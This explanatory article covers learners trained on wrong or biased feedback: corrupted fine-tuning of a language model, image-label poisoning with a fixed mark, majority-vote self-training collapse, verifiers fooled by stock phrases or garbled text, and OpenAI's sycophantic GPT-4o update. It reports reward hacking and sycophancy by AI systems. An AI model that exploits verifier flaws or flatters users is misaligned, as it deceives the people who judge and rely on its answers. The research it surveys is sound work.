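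Every record in this example is true, but the program mistakenly treats the number of records as a measure of crime. Dividing incidents by patrol days would correctly give the same rate in both districts. Danielle Ensign and colleagues analysed predictive policing with this kind of model in 2018. Their mathematical analysis explains how such a program could go wrong, but it isn't evidence of how often police forces have made this mistake.

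### What exploration can repair

Trying neglected options would have helped the learner that abandoned B, but in a large space it matters which ones it tries. In Zhang's simulated search, each run originally had 332 observations, and 19 rankings were wrong. Adding up to ten accurate observations per run at random locations corrected none of them. One observation near the remote region that the program had underrated corrected 13, and five corrected all 19. But Zhang already knew which region to test, and a program that is wrong about an unknown region will not have that information.

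Exploration is also less useful when the feedback is biased. The restaurant site could show different scores to different diners, find that ratings rise by 0.8 for every extra point on display, and correct for this echo. But the corrected score would still be 0.5 too high. Subtracting the echo would leave 0.2θ* + 0.1, and dividing by 0.2 to recover θ* would also multiply the 0.1 bias by five.

| | Fixed data | Self-chosen data |
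|---|---|---|
| **Honest feedback** | The belief approaches the truth if the model is right and the data can settle the question. If the data leave something out, as in the X-ray study, the learner needs different data. | The learner may stop sampling the better option or reach a confounding belief. Exploration repairs this if it reaches the right places and the learner's model allows for the truth. |
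| **Biased feedback** | The learner may settle confidently on a wrong belief. It cannot explore, and more of the same data will not help. | The bias remains, and an echo may amplify it. Exploration can reveal the echo, but it removes the bias only if some of the feedback it reaches is accurate or has a known error. |

A learner can therefore converge on a wrong belief even when its beliefs don't affect its data, as in the bathroom scale example. Zhang trained networks under both fixed and belief-dependent bias, and performance on the true task fell in some experiments of each kind.

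Being able to act can also help a learner, because it can run tests that a passive learner cannot. The restaurant site could hide the score from a random tenth of diners. If these diners rated only their own experience, their average would be 0.1 too high instead of 0.5, and the gap between the two groups would reveal the echo. The remaining 0.1 comes from the form, which both groups fill in.

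## Experiments with persistently wrong feedback

Zhang's October paper tests stable but wrong learning on a language model, image classifiers and simulated walking robots. Each learner starts with a period of correct feedback. Zhang then corrupts part of the feedback and measures how well the learner performs on the original task. Zhang runs every condition five times with different random seeds.

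### A language model trained on inflated answers

Zhang fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems. After 500 steps on correct solutions, Zhang changed the training answers to 1.25 times the true ones for all problems that contained a term such as "percent", "ratio" or "fraction". If a solution reached the correct answer of 40, Zhang kept the working, added a line that multiplied by 1.25, and gave the answer as 50. The training set now held 1,164 of these target problems and 1,746 others with correct answers.

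| Steps with false answers | Training loss | Accuracy on target problems | Accuracy on other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 | 67% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 11% | 75% |
| 3,000 | 0.011 | 6% | 68% |
| 5,000 | 0.008 | 6% | 70% |
| 8,000 | 0.007 | 6% | 70% |

The accuracies come from 207 target problems and 1,112 others in the GSM8K test set, scored against the original answers. By the end, the model got about 13 of the 207 target problems right.

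The falling loss was to be expected, because the model went through the training set about 22 times over 8,000 steps, and a network of this size can memorise 2,910 solutions. But the test problems were new to the model, so it must also have learned the false rule. Checking its answers against any correct answer key would have revealed the problem, since accuracy on the whole test set fell from about 75% to 60%.

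In a second version, the model's own answers affected its later training. After 200 steps on false answers, the model attempted all the target training problems every 500 steps. For a random fifth of them, Zhang switched the training solution to the true or the inflated version, whichever was closer to the model's answer. If the answer was more than 0.5 away from both, the solution stayed the same. Target accuracy was 31% after the first 200 steps and 13% after 1,700. Meanwhile, the loss fell from 0.246 to 0.022, and accuracy on other problems stayed between 71% and 74%.

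The results don't show that this loop did more damage than the fixed false answers. Target accuracy was 16% after 1,200 steps in the loop and 11% after 1,000 steps with fixed answers. The loop reinforced whatever the model was already doing, so it could also have brought back true solutions where the model had not adopted the false ones.

Both versions have a weakness as tests of hidden reliability. Every false solution reached the correct result and then added an extra step that anyone reading the training data could see. The model may still have been able to solve the problems and learned only to multiply by 1.25 at the end. Zhang accepts that the experiment shows a change in the model's final answers but does not establish a change in its reasoning. The paper also reports no comparison run that continued on correct data, so it is unclear how much of the seven-point fall on other problems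 came from the false answers.

### Label errors that did and did not matter

The image experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network first trained on correct data for 30 passes, then on corrupted data for 10 to 50 more. All but one of the corruptions affected only car images. The table gives the average share of normal car images in the test set that the network recognised after training.

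| Corruption | 10 passes | 20 passes | 30 passes | 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to half the car labels | 92% | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| Visual noise on the car images | 91% | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Network relabels the images it finds hardest | 94% | 91% | 93% | 92% |
| Small fixed mark on the car images | 78% | 62% | 58% | 62% |
| Changes to half the car labels that depend on the network's predictions | 50% | 24% | 40% | 23% |

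In the runs with the mark, accuracy on cars was about 90% before the corruption. Zhang did not keep this figure for the random labels or the visual noise, but both clearly did little harm. As with the X-ray view, the network came to rely on the mark, which the test images of cars didn't have.

Half the car labels are changed in both the first and last rows, but the results are very different. If the changes are random and spread evenly over the other nine classes, each of those classes gets under 6% of the labels for cars while "car" keeps 50%, so the network's best guess for a car is still "car".

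In the last row, the false labels are concentrated on one wrong class. When the network classifies a car correctly, there is a 50% chance that the label changes to the network's second-ranked class, perhaps "truck". When the network misclassifies a car as a truck, there is a 50% chance that the label becomes "truck". Either way, "car" and the closest wrong class each get about half of the labels, so small chance differences in training can determine which one the network learns to predict.

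This tie probably explains why the results varied so much between seeds. After 10 passes, the standard deviation across the five runs was 33 percentage points, so the best and worst runs were at least about 60 points apart. Longer exposure did not consistently make the average worse. Training loss rose briefly when the false labels first appeared, then fell, and looked healthy again by the end.

In the third row, after every pass, the network relabelled the 7.5% of training images for which its top two predictions were closest, using its top prediction as the new label. By the end of the longest runs, it had relabelled 70% of the training set. Most of the new labels were presumably right, because the network was already accurate. A measure of how many independent directions its internal features used was 36 after 10 passes and 29 after 50. Internal measures can therefore change substantially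 while accuracy on the original task stays the same.

Zhang used the same mark and relabelling on a second dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, with sports cars as the target. Final average accuracy was between 34% and 59%. The paper doesn't give the accuracy before the corruption, and each run was tested on only 50 images of sports cars, so we can't tell from these results how much accuracy fell.

### Walking robots and the factor 1 − 2*p*

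Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards, and Walker2d is a similar robot with two legs. Zhang trained both with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO estimates the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better the action turned out than the learner expected. It then makes actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely.

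After a million steps of normal training, Zhang began to reverse the sign of each advantage with probability *p*. An action with true advantage A then contributes, on average,

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

This factor is 0.4 when *p* is 0.3, zero when *p* is 0.5, and −0.4 when *p* is 0.7. The table shows how far the true return, the total reward per episode, fell from its level before the corruption. A negative value in the table means the return rose.

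| Task | *p* | 1 − 2*p* | After 250,000 steps | After 500,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.3 | 0.4 | 9% | −1% | 21% |
| Walker2d | 0.3 | 0.4 | −6% | −9% | −15% |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 0 | 53% | 56% | 84% |
| Walker2d | 0.5 | 0 | 10% | 30% | 44% |
| Hopper | 0.7 | −0.4 | 89% | 95% | 98% |
| Walker2d | 0.7 | −0.4 | 50% | 86% | 98% |

With *p* at 0.3, the average update is weaker but still points in the right direction. Ajalloeian and Stich described this kind of bias as harmless because it shrinks along with the true gradient. The Walker2d agent even improved, so it had evidently not finished learning when the corruption began. A control run with correct feedback would have shown how much more it could have improved.

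With *p* at 0.5, the advantages carry no information about which actions are good, so the updates are pure noise. Random changes to a well-tuned gait usually make it worse. These runs therefore show what happens when a learner loses its signal, rather than when it learns a wrong objective. With *p* at 0.7, the updates on average train the learner to do the opposite of what works, and returns fell below 50 in both tasks, from around 3,000 in Hopper.

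The calculation is only approximate for PPO, which limits how far the policy can change and uses each batch of experience ten times. It predicts the direction of learning better than its speed.

These failures would also have been easy to notice, because the environment's rewards stayed correct and an ordinary plot of reward during training would have shown the collapse. The measure that looked healthy was the size of the policy updates. Zhang states that this measure shows only that the policy was still changing without a numerical breakdown, and that the experiments do not establish strict convergence. A sign flip leaves the size of each advantage unchanged, so there was little reason to expect the updates to stop.

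In another Hopper experiment, Zhang subtracted 1 from the reward at every step. The true return fell by 30% to 42%, depending on how long the subtraction lasted. A Hopper episode normally ends when the robot falls, so policies that keep it upright longer lose more reward in total, which can change how policies rank. Zhang describes the shift as a fixed bias that does not change the sign of the advantage, but that would be true only if every episode had the same length, so that every policy lost the same total.

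According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the documentation for the task, the robot receives a bonus of 1 for every step it stays upright, plus a reward equal to its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large movements. Subtracting 1 therefore cancels the bonus. The current edition of the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* adds that older versions gave the bonus even on the step when the robot fell, so the cancellation is exact in Zhang's version.

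Without the bonus, the robot has less reason to avoid falling. Suppose it can choose between a careful gait that never falls and a faster one with a 1 in 300 chance of falling at each step. Zhang's learner discounts future rewards by 1% per step. A constant reward is then worth 100 times its value if the robot never falls, and about 75 times its value with the risky gait. Ignoring the movement cost, the two gaits compare as follows:

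| Gait | Forward reward per step | Value with the bonus | Value without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2.0 | 300 | 200 |
| Risky | 2.8 | 286 | 211 |

The shift makes the risky gait better for the learner. Over an episode of up to 1,000 steps, switching to it would reduce the expected true return from 3,000 to about 1,100. This may have happened in Zhang's experiment, though the paper does not report how often the robot fell. If so, the shift changed the task, and the robot was learning the new task correctly.

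### Self-training on majority votes

Zhang introduced all of these errors deliberately. Language models can also produce misleading feedback for themselves in ordinary training, when they learn without an answer key.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each maths problem 32 times and rewarded every response that agreed with the most common answer. With all three of their training sets, the model's peak accuracy on new problems was roughly double that of the original model. With two of the sets, it was about as high as that of a model trained with the correct answers.

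The third set, DAPO, contained about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy on new problems rose for 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, which is the easiest way to get all 32 responses to agree.

The reward looked excellent, but labelled test problems revealed the failure. Shafayat and colleagues found that correct answers for 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to show when to stop training. During training, the model's outputs also suddenly moved much further from those of the original model. But training with correct answers changes a model too, so this shift was not a sure sign of failure.

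*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model trained on science problems. One problem was to work out how to prepare a sugar solution, and another was to find the top speed of a wheel. In both cases, as in Zhang's maths experiment, the model's working reached the correct result but its final answer was wrong. It answered 0 both times and received the maximum reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

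Self-training can also make individual errors permanent without this kind of collapse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a proposition that rewarding a model's most likely answer drives the probability of that answer to 1, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a model gets one problem right 40% of the time and gives no other answer more than 30% of the time. On a second problem, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time. If training makes the most likely answer certain on both problems, the model's average accuracy rises from 35% to 50%. Its answers will then agree perfectly on both problems, but it will always get the second one wrong.

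This helps explain how the same method can improve a model and also make it more confident in its mistakes. The initial gain depends on the most common answer being right more often than a single random answer.

A separate study, *Co-rewarding* (2025), also reports a sharp decline under majority voting, in experiments with three other Qwen models. But the collapse can be avoided. Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed, so the model could not change the answers it was graded against. Training was more stable and worked about as well. Training only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems also prevented a collapse over three passes, even when the researchers chose those problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed with each other.

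They also saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of a single maths competition. The model's repeated answers to each problem soon all matched, after which the reward provided no further learning signal. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when majority-vote rewards can replace verified ones, and describes the broader question of when training without labels works as unsettled.

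### Imperfect verifiers

When answers can be checked, reinforcement learning usually takes its rewards from a *verifier*, a program or model that marks each solution right or wrong. Let *f*₊ be the share of wrong solutions it accepts and *f*₋ the share of right ones it rejects. A right solution earns 1 − *f*₋ on average and a wrong one earns *f*₊, so the average benefit of being right is

$$J = 1 - f_+ - f_-.$$

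If both error rates are *p*, then *J* is 1 − 2*p*, the same factor as in the robot experiments.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses what this means for GRPO, a popular training method that compares several solutions to the same problem. In their model, wrong solutions disappear if *J* is positive and come to dominate if it is negative. When *J* is positive, verifier errors slow learning but don't change the final result. For example, a verifier that accepts 20% of wrong solutions and rejects 30% of right ones has *J* = 0.5, so the learner should still reach full accuracy eventually. However, the learner must occasionally find a right solution, or there will be none to reinforce.

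Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a small language model learning to write Python. Its accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) had reported a similar threshold for robots, which learned fully from a teacher's yes-or-no feedback as long as it was wrong less than half the time.

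At *J* = 0, the theory predicts no systematic change, but Zhang's robots got much worse at the equivalent point. The theory describes only the average update and leaves out the noise, which is all that remains when the average is zero.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong solution. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the same assumption to derive corrections for verifier errors in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, but point out that real errors depend on the solution's content. They cite research in which language-model judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that began with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

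A verifier can therefore do well in a test and badly in training. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers, 5% of ordinary wrong ones, and 95% of wrong ones that contain a certain phrase. If only one wrong answer in 1,000 contains the phrase, *f*₊ will be about 5% in a test and *J* about 0.85. But wrong answers with the phrase get an average reward of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for right answers, so a learner that discovers this will use the phrase more and more. Once all its wrong answers contain the phrase, *f*₊ is 95% and *J* is −0.05, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

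Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found this kind of failure in real maths verifiers. They started with rule-based programs that compare a model's answer with the correct one. When these programs accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But they rejected 14% of right answers on average, for instance when the model wrote "180 minutes" and the answer key had "3 hours".

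Adding a language model to recheck answers that the rules had rejected raised the trained model's average score on six maths benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. The gap did not close with more training, although Rad and colleagues' theory implies that it should. The likely reason is that the rules do not reject correct answers at random. If they always reject the correct answer to a problem, *J* is zero or less for that problem, even if the average *J* across problems is high.

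Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the checking model. On the difficult cases that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of right answers instead of 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often right. But training with the improved checking model led to *reward hacking*, in which a learner exploits flaws in its reward, and the best score was only 55.6.

The rewards from the improved verifier showed no sign of a problem. Huang and colleagues found it by having another language model, GPT-4o, mark the same responses against the answer key. The two sets of marks diverged as training went on. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but it had agreed closely with human markers on 1,000 examples, and the learner wasn't being trained on its marks.

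In separate tests, meaningless additions such as empty characters or garbled text easily fooled every verifier that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Verifiers that gave a verdict directly were much harder to fool, and Huang and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they used one of them in training.

### When approval is the reward

Human approval is also an imperfect check on correctness. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models trained on human feedback could become more convincing to evaluators without becoming more correct.

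In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's training added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

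The standard evaluations before the release generally looked good, and users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it because of the positive user results.

The trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If users tend to prefer agreeable answers, their ratings will favour a sycophantic model in both training and the trial. A larger trial would have measured that preference more precisely without revealing the problem.

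OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear, and the company began to withdraw the update on Monday. User feedback had helped cause the problem, but it also helped reveal it. The difference may be that people were now describing what was wrong with the model, while a thumbs-up only records that someone liked an answer.

A year later, OpenAI described a less serious case in which the error persisted across several models. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned these creatures higher than other answers to the same task. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its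 mentions of goblins.

The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had reused some of the models' outputs as training examples, so a quirk rewarded in one setting could enter the data for later training. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor.

OpenAI investigated after users complained that the model was overfamiliar and a safety researcher noticed it mentioning goblins. No failed evaluation or unusual training metric had pointed to the problem. Once OpenAI knew which words to count, it could easily see that ChatGPT had been mentioning goblins nearly three times as often since GPT-5.1 arrived.

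## Deciding whether to learn from an experience

The learners in these experiments updated on whatever feedback they received. A more careful learner might first decide whether an experience should change its beliefs at all. In the January preprint, Zhang and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from how to learn stably. A sceptic could reply that a trust weight is just a learning rate, or that a Bayesian learner that accounts for hidden reliability handles both problems in one calculation.

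### Trust weights and learning rates

Zhang and colleagues apply a trust weight by multiplying the gradient:

$$\text{change in } \theta = -\,\eta\,w\,g,$$

where η is the learning rate and *g* is the gradient for that experience. Only the product η*w* affects the update, so a learning rate of 0.1 with a trust weight of 0.3 does exactly the same as a learning rate of 0.03 with full trust. The preprint acknowledges a similarity to methods that adapt learning rates, but says that its own focus is the credibility of experience.

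Clipping fits the same formula. Capping a gradient of 100 at 0.5 is the same as giving it a trust weight of 0.005. So at least one robust method already gives some experiences almost no weight, based on the size of their gradients.

The best argument for keeping the questions apart concerns where the learner ends up. It settles where the weighted gradients balance:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta) = 0.$$

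If every experience has the same weight, the weight cancels out of the average. Suppose a bathroom scale is accurate on 60% of days, when its readings average 70 kg, and reads 5 kg too high on the other days. The average of all the readings is 72 kg, and giving every reading a weight of 0.25 does not change it. Giving only the readings from the bad days a weight of 0.25, and the rest full weight, lowers the average to 70.7 kg. Differences in weight between experiences therefore change the value the learner moves toward, while the overall learning rate mainly affects speed and stability.

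Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that the weights need their own justification. But the update rule is ordinary, so the novelty has to lie in the evidence for the weights, which their scheme takes from the learner's behaviour in training.

### A Bayesian answer to both questions

A Bayesian can include hidden reliability in the likelihood. Let *r* be the prior probability that a piece of feedback is faithful, *p*₁ the distribution of faithful feedback and *p*₀ the distribution of misleading feedback, which in the simplest case does not depend on θ. Then

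$$p(y\,|\,\theta) = r\,p_1(y\,|\,\theta) + (1-r)\,p_0(y),$$

and the gradient of its logarithm is

$$\nabla \log p(y\,|\,\theta) = w\,\nabla \log p_1(y\,|\,\theta), \qquad w = \frac{r\,p_1(y\,|\,\theta)}{r\,p_1(y\,|\,\theta) + (1-r)\,p_0(y)}.$$

Bayes' rule gives *w*, the probability that the feedback is faithful, given the feedback itself and the learner's current beliefs. This probability serves as a trust weight, so the learner doesn't need a separate one.

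Suppose that 90% of a scale's readings are faithful, with noise of 1 kg, and that the rest are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 200 kg. A learner that believes the weight is 70 kg would assign a trust weight of 0.998 to a reading of 71 kg, 0.89 to a reading of 73 kg, and 0.003 to a reading of 75 kg.

This doesn't correct the scale that always reads 2 kg too high, because the model allows for wild readings but not for a constant offset. As readings accumulate around 72 kg, the belief moves toward that value, and a reading of 72 kg then gets a weight of 0.999.

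Reliability often belongs to a source rather than to a single report. Suppose a household is 80% sure that its well is clean, and tests the water with a strip from a cheap pot. Half of these pots are good, with strips that are right 90% of the time. The other half have spoiled, and their strips give a random result. The strip shows contamination. There are four possibilities to consider:

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of this result | Product | Probability after |
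|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean well, good pot | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Clean well, spoiled pot | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Contaminated well, good pot | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Contaminated well, spoiled pot | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The products add up to 0.38, and dividing each one by this total gives the last column. The belief that the well is clean falls to 0.24/0.38, or 0.63. If the household had known that the pot was good, this belief would have fallen to 0.31. Trust in the pot falls from 0.5 to 0.13/0.38, or 0.34, because the result was unexpected.

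The household worked out what the strip's result implied, and its doubt about the pot reduced the effect, so it never had to decide whether to learn from the strip. This method would also let the household learn to read the strips backwards if they were wrong 90% of the time, perhaps because of a misprinted colour chart. With a trust weight between 0 and 1, the most it could do is ignore them. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) point out in *Formal models of source reliability* that a source that is systematically wrong is still related to the truth in a regular way.

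So for a learner with the right model, the two questions have a single answer. But the household had that model because it knew how many pots had spoiled and how a spoiled strip behaves. A neural network trained on a fixed loss usually has no variable for reliability, so its designer has to find another way to decide how much weight each experience gets. For such a learner, asking whether to learn from an experience is a useful reminder that the model leaves out reliability.

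### How trust can lock in an error

Now suppose the household starts 95% sure that the well is clean and keeps testing with strips from the same pot, and every strip shows contamination. The strips' errors are independent, so each result is new evidence.

A learner can handle this by updating all four probabilities after each result. A simpler learner might store just two numbers, its belief about the well and its trust in the pot. It treats the two as unrelated and updates each by Bayes' rule, using the current value of the other.

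| Strips showing contamination | Two numbers: well is clean | Two numbers: pot is good | Four probabilities: well is clean | Four probabilities: pot is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

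The learners agree after one strip, but the one with two numbers has lost track of how the chance that the well is clean depends on the state of the pot. That chance is 95% if the pot has spoiled and only 68% if the pot is good, but this learner uses 89% in both cases. It therefore underestimates how likely a good pot is to give a second bad result, and lowers its trust in the pot again.

The learner with four probabilities also loses trust at first, but regains it because the results agree. A spoiled pot would show contamination five times in a row only about 3% of the time, while a good pot would do so 59% of the time if the well were contaminated.

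With two numbers, trust roughly halves with every new strip, so the later results together have almost no effect, and the belief stays near 0.81 however many strips the household uses.

Whether the learner gets stuck depends on its starting belief. If the learner with two numbers starts at 0.8, its belief falls to 0.63, 0.49, 0.38, 0.27 and 0.18 over the first five strips. Its trust drops to 0.29, but once its belief is below one half, it expects bad results, so each one increases its trust. After ten strips, it gives the well a 0.08% chance of being clean, when the correct figure is 1.1%, so the shortcut has now made it overconfident in the other direction. The threshold is between 0.91 and 0.92, and a learner that starts at 0.92 gets stuck at about 0.63.

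Keeping all four probabilities is not enough if the misleading feedback is consistent. Suppose good strips are always right and spoiled ones always show contamination. The first result lowers the belief from 0.95 to 0.905 because it rules out a clean well with a good pot. Later results don't change it, since the remaining possibilities all predict the same results.

### Judging a source by what one already believes

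Philosophers have studied this problem for human testimony. Merdes and colleagues begin with a woman who sees a distant acquaintance claim on social media that vaccination causes autism. She doubts the claim, so it seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance less. If she had thought the acquaintance reliable, it also seems reasonable for her to take the claim a little more seriously than before.

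Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model of 2003 captures both reactions. A reliable source is never wrong, while an unreliable one asserts the claim with probability *a* whether or not it is true. If the learner gives the claim a probability of *h* and trusts the source to degree *r*, then hearing the claim changes the trust to

$$r' = \frac{hr}{hr + (1-r)\,a}.$$

This is higher than *r* exactly when *h* is greater than *a*. With the usual choice of *a* = ½, a source gains trust by asserting things the learner already thinks more likely than not. Experiments by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch support the model as a description of how people revise their trust.

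People can avoid judging feedback by their own opinions if they later find out what was true. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018) gives the example of a pregnancy test, whose predictions we can eventually compare with the actual outcome. When reliability stays hidden, the learner never sees such an outcome and has to judge feedback by its own beliefs.

In Erik Olsson's 2011 model, the learner has a distribution over how often the source is right, from always to never. Merdes and colleagues note that the model treats successive reports from one source separately to save computation, whereas applications of Bovens and Hartmann's model put them in a single network. Olsson's model therefore takes the same kind of shortcut as the learner with two numbers.

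In Olsson's model, evidence against a belief can strengthen it. Suppose the household is again 95% sure that the well is clean, but considers every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely for its strips. The first bad result doesn't change the household's belief about the well, because the strips' expected accuracy is 50%. But the result lowers that expected accuracy to 35%. The household now thinks the strips are usually wrong, so the second bad result raises its belief that the well is clean to 97%, and the third raises it to 99%.

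A learner that kept the full joint distribution would stay at 95%. Strips that are right 90% of the time in a contaminated well give the same results as strips that are right 10% of the time in a clean one, as with the neighbour's rain reports. Merdes and colleagues object that, in Olsson's model, the learner's prior can determine whether a report counts for or against a claim. They conclude from their simulations that neither model explains how trust in testimony could start without an independent reason for it.

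### Disagreement that outlasts the evidence

If people know how likely each signal is under each possible truth, standard theorems imply that their beliefs will merge as they see more signals. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that even vanishingly small uncertainty about these likelihoods can leave people with substantially different beliefs after infinitely many signals.

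Suppose Ana and Ben start with even odds between two possibilities, A and B, and see the same endless series of signals. In the long run, 70% of the signals point to A. Ana is 99% sure that signals are right between 69% and 71% of the time, while Ben is 99% sure that they are right between 74% and 76% of the time. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all accuracies.

Given the series, either A is true and the signals are 70% accurate, or B is true and they are 30% accurate. Ana finds the first explanation about 5,000 times as plausible, so she becomes nearly certain of A. Ben thought both accuracies equally unlikely, so he stays at even odds forever. If they had each reduced their 1% of doubt to one in a million, Ana would be even more certain and Ben would still be at 50%.

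Ben's problem comes from spreading his doubt evenly. If he had thought an accuracy of 70% a hundred times as plausible as 30%, he would have ended up with odds of 100 to 1 for A. Acemoglu and colleagues also show when a small uncertainty leads only to a small disagreement, so lasting disagreement is possible but not inevitable. Whether it occurs can depend on how people compare explanations that they all consider unlikely, and they may have little evidence for that comparison.

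*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2025) studies people who learn how accurate a source is by comparing its reports with their own reasoning. It finds that small biases in this reasoning can lead to large differences in trust.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a person's reasoning about a long series of factual questions has a correlation of 0.10 with the truth and 0.05 with their party's line, and that the line itself is unrelated to the truth. A source that only repeats the party line will have a correlation of 0.05 with the person's reasoning. If the person knows that their reasoning is weak but assumes that it is unbiased, they will estimate the source's correlation with the truth as

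$$\frac{0.05}{0.10} = 0.5,$$

when it is actually zero. A supporter of the opposing party, with an equal and opposite bias, would get −0.5. Dividing by 0.10 makes the bias ten times as large, and more questions would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

The person may even prefer a slanted source to a perfect one. A source that correlates 0.8 with the truth and 0.6 with the party line would correlate 0.11 with the person's reasoning, compared with 0.10 for a source that is always right. Since no source can do better than always being right, the person would have to conclude that their own reasoning is better than they had thought. People in Gentzkow and colleagues' model may likewise become overconfident in their own reasoning.

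They also find that people who see diverse sources can disagree about as much as people who see only sources that share their ideology. Reading more widely is therefore not enough to correct someone who judges every source by the same biased reasoning. Comparing the sources with one another is a different method, which requires its own assumptions.

### Interpretive blindness

Asher and Hunter (2021), in *Interpretive Blindness*, consider learners who get all their information from text or conversation. Their beliefs affect how they interpret what they read or hear, and those interpretations affect their beliefs. Under certain conditions, this cycle makes learning impossible.

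One possible safeguard is hierarchical Bayesian learning, in which the learner can also revise its beliefs about how to evaluate evidence. Asher and Hunter argue that even this can fail when a body of testimony is *argumentatively complete*, meaning roughly that it contains an answer to every objection.

For example, a newsletter might claim that a vaccine is dangerous and warn that drug companies pay doctors to deny it. A reader who accepts the warning will think a doctor's denial is equally likely whether the vaccine is dangerous or safe, so hearing one won't change the reader's estimate of the odds that it is dangerous. This inference is correct given what the reader assumes about doctors, but that assumption came from the newsletter.

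In *When learning becomes impossible*, Asher and Hunter (2022) describe interpretive blindness as common in society and as a natural consequence of Bayesian inference under mild assumptions. Their formal analysis supports the second claim, that it can happen to a learner who reasons correctly. How common it is remains an empirical question, and many people can check at least some of what they read against their own experience.

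### When feedback about feedback is also fallible

A teacher could tell a learner which feedback to trust, but that advice might also be wrong. *Learning Normativity*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, explores how a machine could learn correct behaviour when every kind of guidance is fallible. Demski's main example is language. Speakers make mistakes, dictionaries contain misspellings and grammatical rules have exceptions, but nearly everyone learns to speak correctly.

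Demski accepts that a Bayesian with the right prior can learn without any perfectly trustworthy feedback, but getting that prior is difficult. It helps if teachers can express uncertainty, for instance by labelling an image as 90% likely to be a cat. But the learner may also need to reinterpret what it was told. It might discover that someone gives worse feedback just before lunch, or that people sometimes mean "bad" when they say "weird". If the meaning of the feedback is open to revision, the designer can't specify in advance how to measure the learner's errors.

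This leads to a regress. Designers who can't write down the right values could have the machine learn them from people. They would then need a rule for learning values, and that rule might also be wrong, so they could have the machine learn it too. Each step helps, but leaves the designers another rule to specify.

A separate overseer does not end the regress because, as Demski points out in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, if one part of a system judges the rest, nothing judges that part. Leaving the higher levels undecided also fails, because a learner that is very unsure how to learn can learn almost nothing. The household that considered every accuracy equally likely had this problem, since correct inference would have kept it at 95% whatever the strips showed.

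Demski suggests a single learner that works on all the levels at once and carries lessons from one to another. For example, a preference for simple explanations is a reasonable starting point at nearly every level. The essay outlines a first attempt based on *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the top few per cent of options instead of always taking the highest-ranked one, because the ranking may be wrong. Demski offers it as a proof of concept, so it doesn't show that a working system could recover from bad feedback at every level.

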